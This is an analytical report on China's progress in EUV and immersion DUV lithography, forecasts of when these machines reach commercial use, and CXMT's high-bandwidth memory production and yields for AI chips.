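Langdao probably measured its 15 W of EUV light near the plasma, unless its efficiency is well above 2%. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives the company's efficiency figure as more than 2%. At exactly 2%, the laser would produce 20 W of EUV light at the plasma, and three-quarters of it would have to reach the main machine to leave 15 W there. In ASML's source, only about a fifth does. If Langdao did measure near the plasma, perhaps 3 or 4 W would reach the main machine, enough for about three wafers an hour.

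Langdao's product page describes the model as a low-power source. The company is developing a stronger one, and staff at the fair expected mass production in three to five years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that the South Korean firm Esol could make a similar claim. Esol has printed a pattern with one of the EUV sources it builds for inspection, but Ahn thinks this means little for commercial chip production.

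Langdao's claim that 90% of the components are Chinese may matter more than the source's power. If the claim is accurate, Chinese suppliers can already make most of a small EUV source. But the remaining 10% could include the hardest parts to make, and the components would have to withstand far more heat and debris in a 250 W source.

### Other ways to make EUV light

Lin Nan, a former head of light-source technology at ASML, leads a group that replaces the carbon dioxide laser with a solid-state one. China has a strong solid-state laser industry, and using these lasers may avoid some foreign patents. According to Asia Times, Lin's group converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, compared with the 5.5% that commercial production needs, and thinks 6% is possible in theory.

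The group's efficiency of 3.42% is already fairly close to 5%. Producing 1,000 W of EUV light at the plasma would take a 29 kW laser instead of a 20 kW one. The laser in the experiment delivered up to 0.6 joules per pulse, which would be 30 kW if it fired 50,000 times a second, but laboratory lasers of this kind usually fire far more slowly. The group has shown that single pulses can make EUV light efficiently, and it now needs a laser that can repeat them fast enough for production.

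A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology does most of the heating with electricity. A laser vaporises some tin, and a high-voltage current between electrodes turns the vapour into plasma. This design is simpler, but its electrodes sit beside the plasma and wear out. Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2024) simulated a source of this type in *激光诱导放电等离子体极紫外光源的研究* and found that it converted 0.23% of the energy into EUV light. At that efficiency, 1,000 W of EUV light would take more than 400 kW of electricity, though Harbin's design may be more efficient.

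Estimates of the power of such sources vary. Chinese media put Harbin's at about 100 W, according to Asia Times. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* dismisses China's discharge source as a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power. It also argues that ASML chose the more complex laser design because a stronger source makes its customers much more profitable.

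A country without access to ASML's machines could accept lower profits. If the full 100 W reached the main part of the machine, the formula would give 63 wafers an hour. With nine EUV passes per wafer and each machine running 60% of the time, seven machines could handle 20,000 wafers a month, which is Nikkei Asia's estimate of China's advanced output in early 2026. The same output would take two of ASML's current machines, or 35 machines with a 15 W source. A 100 W source would be useful to China, provided it was reliable and the rest of the machine worked.

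Hefei Lumiverse, another Chinese company, has a desktop source that uses very short laser pulses to generate EUV light without a tin plasma. According to a news report reposted on SemiWiki, a spokesman said that a customer had used it to produce 14 nm chips. A SemiWiki user suggested that the customer probably used it for inspection, which is much more plausible because IBS Electronics puts the source's output at around one microwatt, 600 million times less than ASML's 600 W.

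Tsinghua University's most ambitious scheme, called steady-state microbunching, would use a particle accelerator to make EUV light. Electrons circling in a ring give off light when magnets bend their path, but the light waves from different electrons are normally out of step. If a laser first gathers the electrons into clusters shorter than the light's wavelength, the waves add up and the power rises steeply.

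In 2021, researchers from Tsinghua and two German institutes reported demonstrating the basic mechanism at a ring in Berlin. A laser imposed a pattern on the electrons, which still emitted light in step after a full lap. The laser's wavelength was 1,064 nm, nearly 80 times that of EUV light, and the researchers did not maintain the pattern continuously, so the experiment produced neither EUV light nor a steady beam.

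An accelerator would produce no tin debris, and one large ring might supply several lithography machines with light. Each machine would still need a mask, precise stages and mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

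## When will Chinese lithography machines be ready for mass production?

China now builds its own immersion DUV machines, but chipmakers are still testing the first few. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making them. A day later, Reuters (carried by The Standard, 2026) named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as its first customers.

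A month earlier, forecasters had estimated that Chinese immersion machines would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The five machines on trial probably don't make that forecast outdated, although some news outlets concluded that they did. They are a first product, and the forecast was about large-scale use for 7 nm chips.

### What Aishengna has built

Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders. Its registered capital is 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), enough to buy around 11 of ASML's immersion machines. Reuters' source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a startup linked to Huawei. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) cautions that only this one unnamed source identified Aishengna as the maker. Company records give the source's account some support, since they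 list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address.

The machine was probably developed from the Yuliangsheng model that SMIC has been testing since September 2025. TrendForce describes that model as a 28 nm machine, meaning it can print 28 nm chips without multipatterning. It could in principle make 7 nm chips in several passes, as ASML's machines do, but only if its overlay is accurate enough. Nobody has published its overlay error, speed, defect rate or uptime. All About Industries points out that without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether it is ready for a factory. Reuters' source said it was still far from matching ASML's competing models.

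Most of the machines' parts are Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026), some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers held back production in 2026. The MATCH Act could cut off the Japanese parts, since its June version covers Chinese toolmakers' plants. The machines will also need imported photoresist for some time, because James puts Chinese suppliers' share of immersion photoresist at under 1%.

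Reports conflict on whether Aishengna has delivered its first five machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said on 30 July that it had. Two days earlier, Reuters had described the deliveries as still to come, and in September TrendForce still described them as planned for the year. Tom's Hardware says chipmakers will use the first machines to validate the design on production lines, not for volume output. If validation takes 16 months, as in the worked timeline for an unproven Chinese tool, machines delivered between July and December 2026 would start regular production between November 2027 and April 2028.

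SMEE still makes machines under its own name. In November 2026 it showed new models for wafers and packaging, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE claims that over 90% of the key components in its wafer machines are Chinese and that these machines are moving into volume production. These claims may not apply to immersion machines, since nearly all the wafer machines SMEE has sold use longer wavelengths and simpler optics.

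### SMEE's record

SMEE's history is a good reason to wait for production data. In 2002 a state research programme assigned the new company to build a dry (non-immersion) 193 nm machine. It fell well short, and the government renewed the effort in 2008. In 2011 SMEE produced a machine with a 248 nm laser, which brought in about $50 million before the company dropped it for lack of interest. That year it also built a prototype of the 90 nm machine that hardly anyone bought. Its packaging machines sold better, and in 2025 it moved that business into a separate company, AMIES.

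Rumours of a 28 nm machine have circulated for years. An SMEE shareholder announced one online in December 2023, then quickly deleted the post. In September 2024 China's industry ministry listed two new DUV machines as breakthroughs but said they were not yet on the market, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"*. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a machine with "800" in its model number, as in that of its planned 28 nm machine, but the contract was probably for a less advanced model that uses 248 nm light.

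Chinese fabs avoided Chinese lithography machines as long as they could buy better ones. AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese chip executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that homegrown lithography equipment was "only theoretically usable". The most encouraging part of the July news may therefore be that three customers, all among China's most important chipmakers, are due to run Aishengna's machines on real wafers, which is how toolmakers find out what to fix.

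### A forecast based on ASML's history

In June 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project and The Substrate estimated when Chinese lithography machines would enter large-scale commercial use. Their forecast covers immersion DUV machines making 7 nm chips and EUV machines making 5 nm chips. A machine that made only a few working chips in a laboratory would not count.

Both of their methods rest on how long the same steps took elsewhere, mostly at ASML:

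| Year | Type | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | DUV | Nikon delivers the first DUV machine for research |
| 1991 | DUV | ASML ships its first DUV machine, with a 248 nm laser |
| 1998 | DUV | ASML ships its first 193 nm machine |
| 2004 | DUV | ASML ships its first immersion machine |
| 2009 | DUV | ASML ships the NXT:1950i, the first of its main immersion line |
| 2015 | DUV | ASML ships the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips |
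| 2018 | DUV | TSMC begins commercial 7 nm production with immersion machines |
| 1997 | EUV | An industry consortium begins commercial development; ASML joins in 1999 |
| 2006–2008 | EUV | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2010 | EUV | ASML ships its first full prototype |
| 2017 | EUV | ASML ships its first machine for high-volume production |
| 2019 | EUV | Samsung and TSMC begin commercial production at 7 nm |
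| 2020 | EUV | TSMC begins commercial production at 5 nm |

The industry-level method takes the time the world's chip industry needed to go from starting work on a technology to using it commercially. It adds that period to the year China started:

Chinese date = Chinese start + (commercial use elsewhere − start elsewhere)

The product-level method looks for the old ASML machine that most resembles China's best current one, and assumes that China will need as long as ASML did from there:

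Chinese date = year of the Chinese machine + (commercial use elsewhere − year of the similar ASML machine)

The forecasters compared Yuliangsheng's 28 nm prototype to ASML's machines of 2007, two years before the NXT:1950i. They compared the Shenzhen EUV prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006–2008, and thought it was less advanced than ASML's full prototype of 2010 because it depends on salvaged and second-hand parts.

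| Method | Machine | Time needed elsewhere | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | DUV, earliest | 1988–2018, 30 years | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| Industry | DUV, latest | 1991–2018, 27 years | 2011, SMEE's 248 nm machine | 2038 |
| Product | DUV, earliest | 2007–2015, 8 years | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2033 |
| Product | DUV, latest | 2007–2018, 11 years | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2036 |
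| Industry | EUV, earliest | 1997–2020, 23 years | 2015, Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
| Industry | EUV, latest | 1997–2020, 23 years | 2021, serious development | 2044 |
| Product | EUV, earliest | 2008–2020, 12 years | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| Product | EUV, latest | 2006–2020, 14 years | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

The midpoints are 2035 and 2034–2035 for immersion DUV, and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. AI Futures Project presents these dates as base rates, or starting points that a forecaster should adjust for differences between China and ASML.

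### How much the dates depend on the choices behind them

The two methods agree closely on DUV, but this is weaker support than it seems because both rely on ASML's history and mostly on the same end date. The forecasters left out Nikon, which also sold immersion machines, because ASML has nearly the whole market. For EUV, they had no second success to include, since Nikon and Canon both tried to develop machines and gave up. A method based only on ASML can estimate when China might succeed, but not how likely it is to fail altogether.

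Another problem with the industry-level method probably makes its dates too late. Chipmakers moved to smaller transistors one generation at a time, and none of them had a use for a 7 nm machine in 1998. ASML was selling the NXT:1980Di three years before TSMC's 7 nm process entered production. Some of those 27 to 30 years were therefore spent waiting for demand, whereas Chinese chipmakers already want 7 nm machines.

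The estimates also depend heavily on the starting year. SMEE's first attempt failed, so 2008, when the government renewed the effort, is as reasonable a start as 2002. A 2008 start with the same 30-year gap would move the earliest DUV date from 2032 to 2038, the latest date in the original range. For EUV, 2015 is the year of a government plan, and the 1997 consortium built on research from the 1980s. If the count began in 1985 instead of 1997, the same method would put Chinese EUV between 2050 and 2056.

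The product-level method avoids most of these disputes, but its result moves by one year for every year of error in the comparison. The DUV forecast would be 2036–2039 if the Yuliangsheng prototype was no better than ASML's first immersion machine of 2004, and 2031–2034 if it was already as good as the NXT:1950i of 2009. Without published performance figures, 2031–2039 reflects the uncertainty better than 2033–2036.

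### Whether the July news refutes the forecast

ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the news with a forecast that was "barely a month old". The title misstates the forecast, which gave 2032 as its earliest date and the mid-2030s as its middle estimate. The headline of James's article also misstates it, giving 2038, the latest date in the range, as the year a Chinese machine capable of 7 nm would be complete.

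Aishengna's plans fit the forecast fairly well. AI Futures Project had expected Yuliangsheng to have a commercial machine roughly as good as the NXT:1950i in 2027. ASML took six years to go from that model to the NXT:1980Di. At that pace, the earliest date is again 2033. If the machines of 2026 are already as good as the NXT:1950i, China is a year ahead of the forecast and the range becomes 2032–2035.

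Those six years of work mainly made the later ASML model faster and more accurate at placing patterns. Both models use the same wavelength and numerical aperture, so they can print equally fine lines in a single exposure. But a fab needs the added speed and accuracy when one layer takes several exposures. Aishengna could therefore have a machine that works well at 28 nm and still be years from one that makes 7 nm chips at a tolerable yield.

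If SMIC used many Aishengna machines for the finest layers of 7 nm chips before about 2031, that would be stronger evidence against the forecast. AI Futures Project itself says wide use of Chinese machines at SMIC would matter far more than any announcement of a breakthrough.

### What other forecasters expect

The bank UBS is more optimistic about DUV. In September 2026 it predicted that China would reach high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years (2028 to 2031). Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* takes this to include Chinese chipmakers' use of the machines. However, UBS did not specify 7 nm chips, and a machine can sell in large numbers for making 28 nm chips long before it is good enough for 7 nm.

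UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. The comparison with ASML in 2004 comes from the same research note, by a team under the analyst Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, so the two claims aren't independent. The team based the comparison on patents for light sources and lasers, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Those patents reveal little about mirrors, which are probably the weakest part of the Chinese programme. The comparison may fit DUV better, since ASML shipped its first immersion DUV machine in 2004.

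Several people have estimated China's lag behind ASML without giving a date for EUV. If the lag stays constant, adding it to 2020, when TSMC began 5 nm production with EUV, gives a comparable date:

- **ASML's chief executive, 2024:** a lag of 10–15 years, which gives 2030–2035.
- **A Zeiss executive, in *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026):** about 15 years, which gives 2035.
- **AI Futures Project's product-level method:** 17–19 years, which gives 2037–2039.
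- **UBS:** 22 years, which gives 2042.

These forecasters disagree by as much as 12 years. The two executives see more of the technology than anyone else on the list, but they were speaking in general terms and may not have meant commercial EUV production.

Other apparent disagreements come from different milestones. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have entirely Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. This is compatible with AI Futures Project's later dates. ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so a Chinese machine at that stage in 2030 could be one to 14 years from commercial 5 nm production. That would mean 2031 to 2044, which includes AI Futures Project's whole range.

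AI Futures Project considers public forecasting platforms useful but says their forecasts are sensitive to how questions are worded. It cites the RAND Forecasting Initiative and Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. One Metaculus question asks when China will have a "fully functional" EUV machine, and a single prototype might meet that description. In 2021 CSET asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, which is a much harder goal.

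News reports also sometimes attach the same date to different milestones. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) gives 2028 as China's target for mass-producing EUV machines, but Reuters' sources gave that year as the target for the first working chips. The Star also quotes EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho, who thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but high-volume manufacturing is unlikely within ten years.

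The next table puts the dates in rough order of difficulty for each type of machine.

| Milestone | Date | Who expects or plans it |
|---|---|---|
| DUV: first machines on trial in fabs | 2026 | Aishengna, in The Standard |
| DUV: about 20 machines a year | 2027 | Aishengna, in The Standard |
| DUV: machines without foreign parts | By 2030 | Dylan Patel |
| DUV: high-volume production | 2028–2031 | UBS, in TrendForce |
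| DUV: large-scale use for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | AI Futures Project |
| EUV: first working chips | 2028–2030 | Reuters' sources |
| EUV: pre-commercial machines | By 2030 | Dylan Patel |
| EUV: high-volume manufacturing | After 2036 | Ahn, in The Star |
| EUV: large-scale use for 5 nm chips | 2037–2044 | AI Futures Project |

Forecasts for harder milestones generally give later dates, so the forecasts are more compatible than they appear in headlines. Chinese industry leaders have similar expectations. In their March 2026 article calling China's equipment industry weak, Wang Yangyuan and colleagues proposed three goals for the five-year plan that ends in 2030: secure 28 nm production, stable 14 nm production and trial operation of a 7 nm line equipped entirely with Chinese tools. They were arguing for a national effort and had good reason to set ambitious goals, yet they proposed only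 a trial 7 nm line by 2030. Large-scale use would come some years later.

### What five or 25 machines would add

If Aishengna keeps to its plan, it will have built about 25 machines by the end of 2027. Their effect on chip output depends on how fast and reliable they are. The table uses the earlier range of 34 to 60 immersion passes for each advanced wafer. One row assumes that the machines match ASML's, at about 127,000 exposures a month each. The other assumes that each machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 40% of the time, which gives about 43,000 exposures a month. The lower figures are hypothetical, but a new machine could easily perform that badly.

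| Advanced wafers per month | 5 machines | 25 machines |
|---|---|---|
| As productive as ASML's | 11,000–19,000 | 53,000–94,000 |
| About a third as productive | 4,000–6,000 | 18,000–32,000 |

Even the lower result for 25 machines is close to the 20,000 advanced wafers a month that Nikkei Asia's sources gave for all of China in early 2026. Actual output in 2027 will be far lower because chipmakers will still be validating many of the machines and CXMT will use some of them for memory. The overlay may also not be good enough for 7 nm chips.

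The machines could still help with advanced chips indirectly. A fab could use Chinese machines for its 28 nm work and move the ASML machines this frees to 7 nm production. If each Chinese machine were a third as productive as an ASML one, 25 of them would free about eight ASML machines, enough for 17,000 to 30,000 advanced wafers a month. SMIC and Hua Hong both make large numbers of older chips, so both have work they could shift to Chinese machines.

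Aishengna's production remains small next to ASML's. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. That increase of about 39 machines is nearly twice Aishengna's planned output for 2027. If Aishengna then doubled its output every year, it would make 80 machines in 2029 and have built 145 in total, fewer than the roughly 180 that China imported between 2021 and 2024.

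Chinese chipmakers can wait for better versions of Aishengna's machines. Gerke reports in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that they have stockpiled enough ASML equipment for several years of expansion. Until that runs out, Aishengna's machines will mainly be a backup in case a ban stops the servicing of foreign ones.

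## Why does high-bandwidth memory limit Chinese AI chips?

Huawei has more processor dies than it can turn into its best AI chips, because each of those chips also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026. CXMT has come closest. It has sent samples of a generation called HBM3E to Chinese chip designers, but only 20–30% of what it produces works, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

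The recent generations of HBM, from oldest to newest, are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E.

### Why AI chips need such fast memory

A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 80 billion parameters, stores each in one byte and uses all of them for every token. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, can read 4 terabytes (TB) a second, so reading the parameters takes 20 milliseconds. The chip can do about a thousand trillion operations a second and needs two per parameter, so the arithmetic takes only 0.16 milliseconds. The processor therefore spends about 99% of the time waiting for data.

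An operator can fill some of that time by answering many users at once, since the chip can read the parameters once and apply them to every user's next token. But the chip also stores data about the earlier text of each conversation and has to read that separately for each user, so memory speed still limits how quickly it can answer.

HBM is fast because it has so many connections. According to Notebookcheck's summary of the industry standard, an HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines that typically carry 9.6 billion bits a second each, or about 1.2 TB a second in total. Each line is no faster than one in good phone memory. CXMT's LPDDR5X, a low-power memory for phones, carries up to 10.7 billion bits a second per line, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). A phone typically has only 64 such lines, for a total of 85 gigabytes (GB) a second.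 To connect a thousand lines for every few dies, a manufacturer has to stack the dies and put the stack right beside the processor.

### How memory makers build a stack

1. A fab makes wafers of DRAM dies. It also etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, will carry signals and power through the stack.
2. The manufacturer tests every die on the wafer and records which ones work.
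3. It glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds the back away until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. This exposes the lower ends of the copper connections.
4. A saw or laser cuts the wafer into separate dies.
5. A bonding machine places the working dies one by one on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. Tiny bumps of solder join each die to the one below.
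6. The manufacturer fills the gaps with a protective material and tests the whole stack.

Thin dies bend and crack easily, and the heat of bonding makes both worse. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Wang, Xie and Patel also list thermal stress, warping and faulty bonds as causes of failure. Even the leading manufacturers still struggle with these problems. Wang and colleagues think supply is one reason Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will probably use stacks of 12 dies instead of 16.

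China can still buy most of the machines for these steps. Epoch AI finds that American controls cover the tools that fill the vertical connections with copper and some of those that etch them. The controls place limited restrictions on grinding machines and none on the tools for cutting dies or attaching wafers to carriers. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that the packaging firm JCET showed a package for HBM3E at a trade fair in 2026, with a target of 960 GB a second per stack.

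### How losses multiply in a stack

One bad layer usually ruins a whole stack. If each layer has the same chance s of bonding correctly, the chance that a stack of n layers works is sⁿ.

| Success per layer | 8-layer stack | 12-layer stack |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% |
| 95.6% | 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

This assumes that the manufacturer tests its dies first and stacks only those that work. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's dies for HBM3 pass testing. If CXMT stacked dies without testing them, only about one 8-layer stack in 4,400 would contain eight good dies.

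They also estimate that 70% of CXMT's 8-layer stacks work after assembly, which matches the third row of the table if all the losses come from bonding. Multiplying 35% by 70% gives an overall yield of about 25%, the middle of the range that Reuters' sources gave four months later.

In this example, one wafer is assumed to hold 500 dies, and each die holds 3 GB, as in standard HBM3E.

| | 8-layer stacks | 12-layer stacks |
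|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafer | 500 | 500 |
| Working dies, at 35% | 175 | 175 |
| Stacks assembled | 22 | 14–15 |
| Share that work | 70% | 58% |
| Working stacks | 15 | 8–9 |
| Total memory | 370 GB | 310 GB |

Taller stacks fit more memory beside each processor, but if CXMT built them, it would get about a sixth less memory from the same wafer. At SK Hynix's overall yield, which Reuters' sources put at around 70%, the wafer would give 44 working 8-layer stacks, almost three times as many as CXMT gets.

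CXMT loses more of its output in making memory dies than in stacking them, according to figures from Wang and colleagues, though they call stacking the company's main obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield from 25% to 35%, while increasing the share of working dies to 85%, the low end of what they consider normal for mature DRAM of this generation, would raise it to 60%. Stacking becomes a bigger problem at 12 layers, and a bonding process that damages dies may be harder to fix than a production process that leaves too many flaws in them.

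Die size helps explain why so many HBM dies fail. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that HBM3 dies are three to four times the size of ordinary DDR5 dies. If 75% of CXMT's ordinary dies worked, the simple yield formula would give about 37% for dies 3.5 times as large. HBM dies must also meet stricter limits on speed and heat.

### CXMT's route from ordinary memory to HBM

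CXMT began in 2016 as a joint project of the city of Hefei and Zhu Yiming, the founder of the memory-chip designer GigaDevice. Wang and colleagues trace its technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents, hired some of its engineers and, by its own leaders' account, obtained 2.8 TB of its technical documents. CXMT got its memory cell design from Qimonda. The cell has a control wire sunk into a trench and takes up a quarter less area than the older layout. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use the same basic design.

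Even with this head start, CXMT took three years to make its first commercial DRAM, a DDR4 chip that Liao's *CXMT IPO* dates to 2019. It took nine years to make an annual profit. By then it had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan, or about $5 billion. It could survive them because Hefei's government, which had paid for 80% of the project's first phase, kept investing.

CXMT has nearly caught up in ordinary memory on some measures. It had 10% of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier. A source in China's phone industry told Yicai that CXMT's LPDDR5X matched leading competitors on published specifications. But Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's DDR5 still costs over 30% more per bit to make than the three leaders' does, and its ordinary chips don't need the vertical connections and stacking that high-bandwidth memory requires.

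CXMT worked with the packaging firm Tongfu to make its first HBM samples, which were of an older generation, according to Potkin and Baptista's *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets*. By October 2025 it had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. A month earlier, Chen and Li's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* had cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT might mass-produce the next generation, HBM3E, also in 2026.

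The schedule soon slipped. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed delays to technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers. Wccftech later reported that CXMT had postponed its HBM3 project to the second half of the year. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that the company was still struggling to stabilise its supply of 8-layer HBM3 and might skip that generation in favour of HBM3E.

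### Which stage CXMT has reached

On 31 August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* said that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing the memory with their processors and hoped to use it in products in 2027, when CXMT planned to expand production.

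On 28 October, however, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production over the next two months. This contradicts the earlier report only if both refer to production for sale. The earlier report more likely described the trial runs from which CXMT took its samples. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* supports this reading, since risk production means making wafers before the process has passed all its tests.

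CXMT had therefore reached samples and trial production by early December 2026. Its first commercial HBM3E may come by the end of the month, and mass production is unlikely before 2027. The company has sent customers two designs, one changed to raise yields, so it may still be choosing what to mass-produce.

CXMT is going ahead with HBM sales at yields that would normally make a company wait, because Chinese designers can hardly get HBM elsewhere. What they find through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose.

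### How many wafers will CXMT use for HBM?

Estimates of CXMT's HBM capacity at the end of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Borecraft's May 2026 blog post, *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike*, says the company is moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, or 20% of its output. Wang and colleagues expect 30,000. Their estimate is better because they checked it against CXMT's stock-market filings, which show that ordinary memory brought in about 99% of revenue in 2025. The larger figure seems to come from a plan for HBM3 made before the delays.

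The table gives Wang and colleagues' forecast of wafers per month at the end of each year.

| | All DRAM | HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Even 30,000 wafers a month may be too high for 2026. At 15 working stacks per wafer, as in the example above, that capacity would produce about 450,000 stacks a month, which seems inconsistent with the "limited production" that Reuters' source expected for November and December. CXMT may reach the forecast a few quarters late, or it may install the machines before it runs them at full speed.

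By 2028 CXMT would have 12% of the world's HBM wafers, up from 1% in 2025. Its share of usable HBM would be smaller unless its yields improve. If its overall yield stayed at 25% and every other supplier matched SK Hynix's 70%, those wafers would give it less than 5% of the world's HBM.

CXMT has a strong financial reason not to move faster into HBM. According to Wang and colleagues, a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a severe global shortage has made ordinary DRAM very profitable. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. The prospectus for its stock-market listing sets aside 29.5 billion yuan for production lines and research but does not mention HBM.

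The forecast for 2027 and 2028 therefore assumes that the Chinese government will press CXMT to make more HBM than would be most profitable. That is plausible, since state investors hold more than 30% of the company. A fall in DRAM prices would also encourage CXMT to make more HBM by making it relatively more attractive, but would leave the company less money for new production lines.

### XMC, YMTC and smaller producers

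XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker controlled by the flash-memory company YMTC, started an HBM project with enough equipment for around 3,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. Its stacks use hybrid bonding, as YMTC's flash memory already does. Epoch AI assumes that XMC will produce a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and supply all of it to Huawei.

YMTC could become a larger supplier later. Borecraft reports that roughly half the capacity of YMTC's new plant is for DRAM and that the company is working on HBM. Notebookcheck has also described a possible partnership between YMTC and CXMT. But YMTC is new to DRAM, and CXMT took six years to get from its first DRAM product to HBM3 samples.

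Another Chinese memory maker, JHICC, already produces the older HBM2E. According to TrendForce, its yields have improved, but it makes only small amounts, mainly for testing and niche products.

### How far behind Chinese HBM is

CXMT's lag depends on whether one counts samples or sales. Samsung said in July 2026 that it had expanded sales of HBM4 and sent customers samples of HBM4E. CXMT's HBM3E samples are two generations behind Samsung's samples. Reuters puts CXMT at least one generation behind in commercial production, which is generous to CXMT because the company had not yet begun selling HBM3E.

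SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT will be about three to four years behind if it starts in 2027. Analysts gave DIGITIMES the same estimate in 2025. Chen and Li reported a much shorter gap of two years, assuming mass production in 2026.

The performance lag is longer. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in June 2022, which would put CXMT roughly five years behind.

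The leading memory makers are also still improving quickly. According to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026), Samsung will present a 12-layer HBM4E design in February 2027 that carries 4.35 TB a second. One such stack would carry more data per second than all the memory on Huawei's 950DT combined.

### How Huawei copes with the shortage

Chinese companies have met much of the shortfall with foreign stacks they bought before the December 2024 rule, but Epoch AI expects those stacks to run out in 2026.

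Huawei also conserves its HBM supply with the 950PR, which has the same processor dies as the 950DT but slower memory. That memory is probably close to LPDDR, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's low memory speed and a purported photograph in which the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. If the modules contain LPDDR5X like CXMT's, the 950PR needs about 1,200 data lines, only slightly more than a single HBM stack has, to reach its 1.6 TB a second.

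The 950PR works best for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the parameters. The 950DT is better for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer token by token. The table compares the two chips for one user of the 80-billion-parameter model described earlier. The times are theoretical minimums and ignore the stored data about earlier text.

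| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB, or 96 GB in a smaller version |
| Memory speed | 1.6 TB a second | 4 TB a second |
| Reading a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Writing one token | 50 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Writing an answer of 500 tokens | 25 seconds | 10 seconds |

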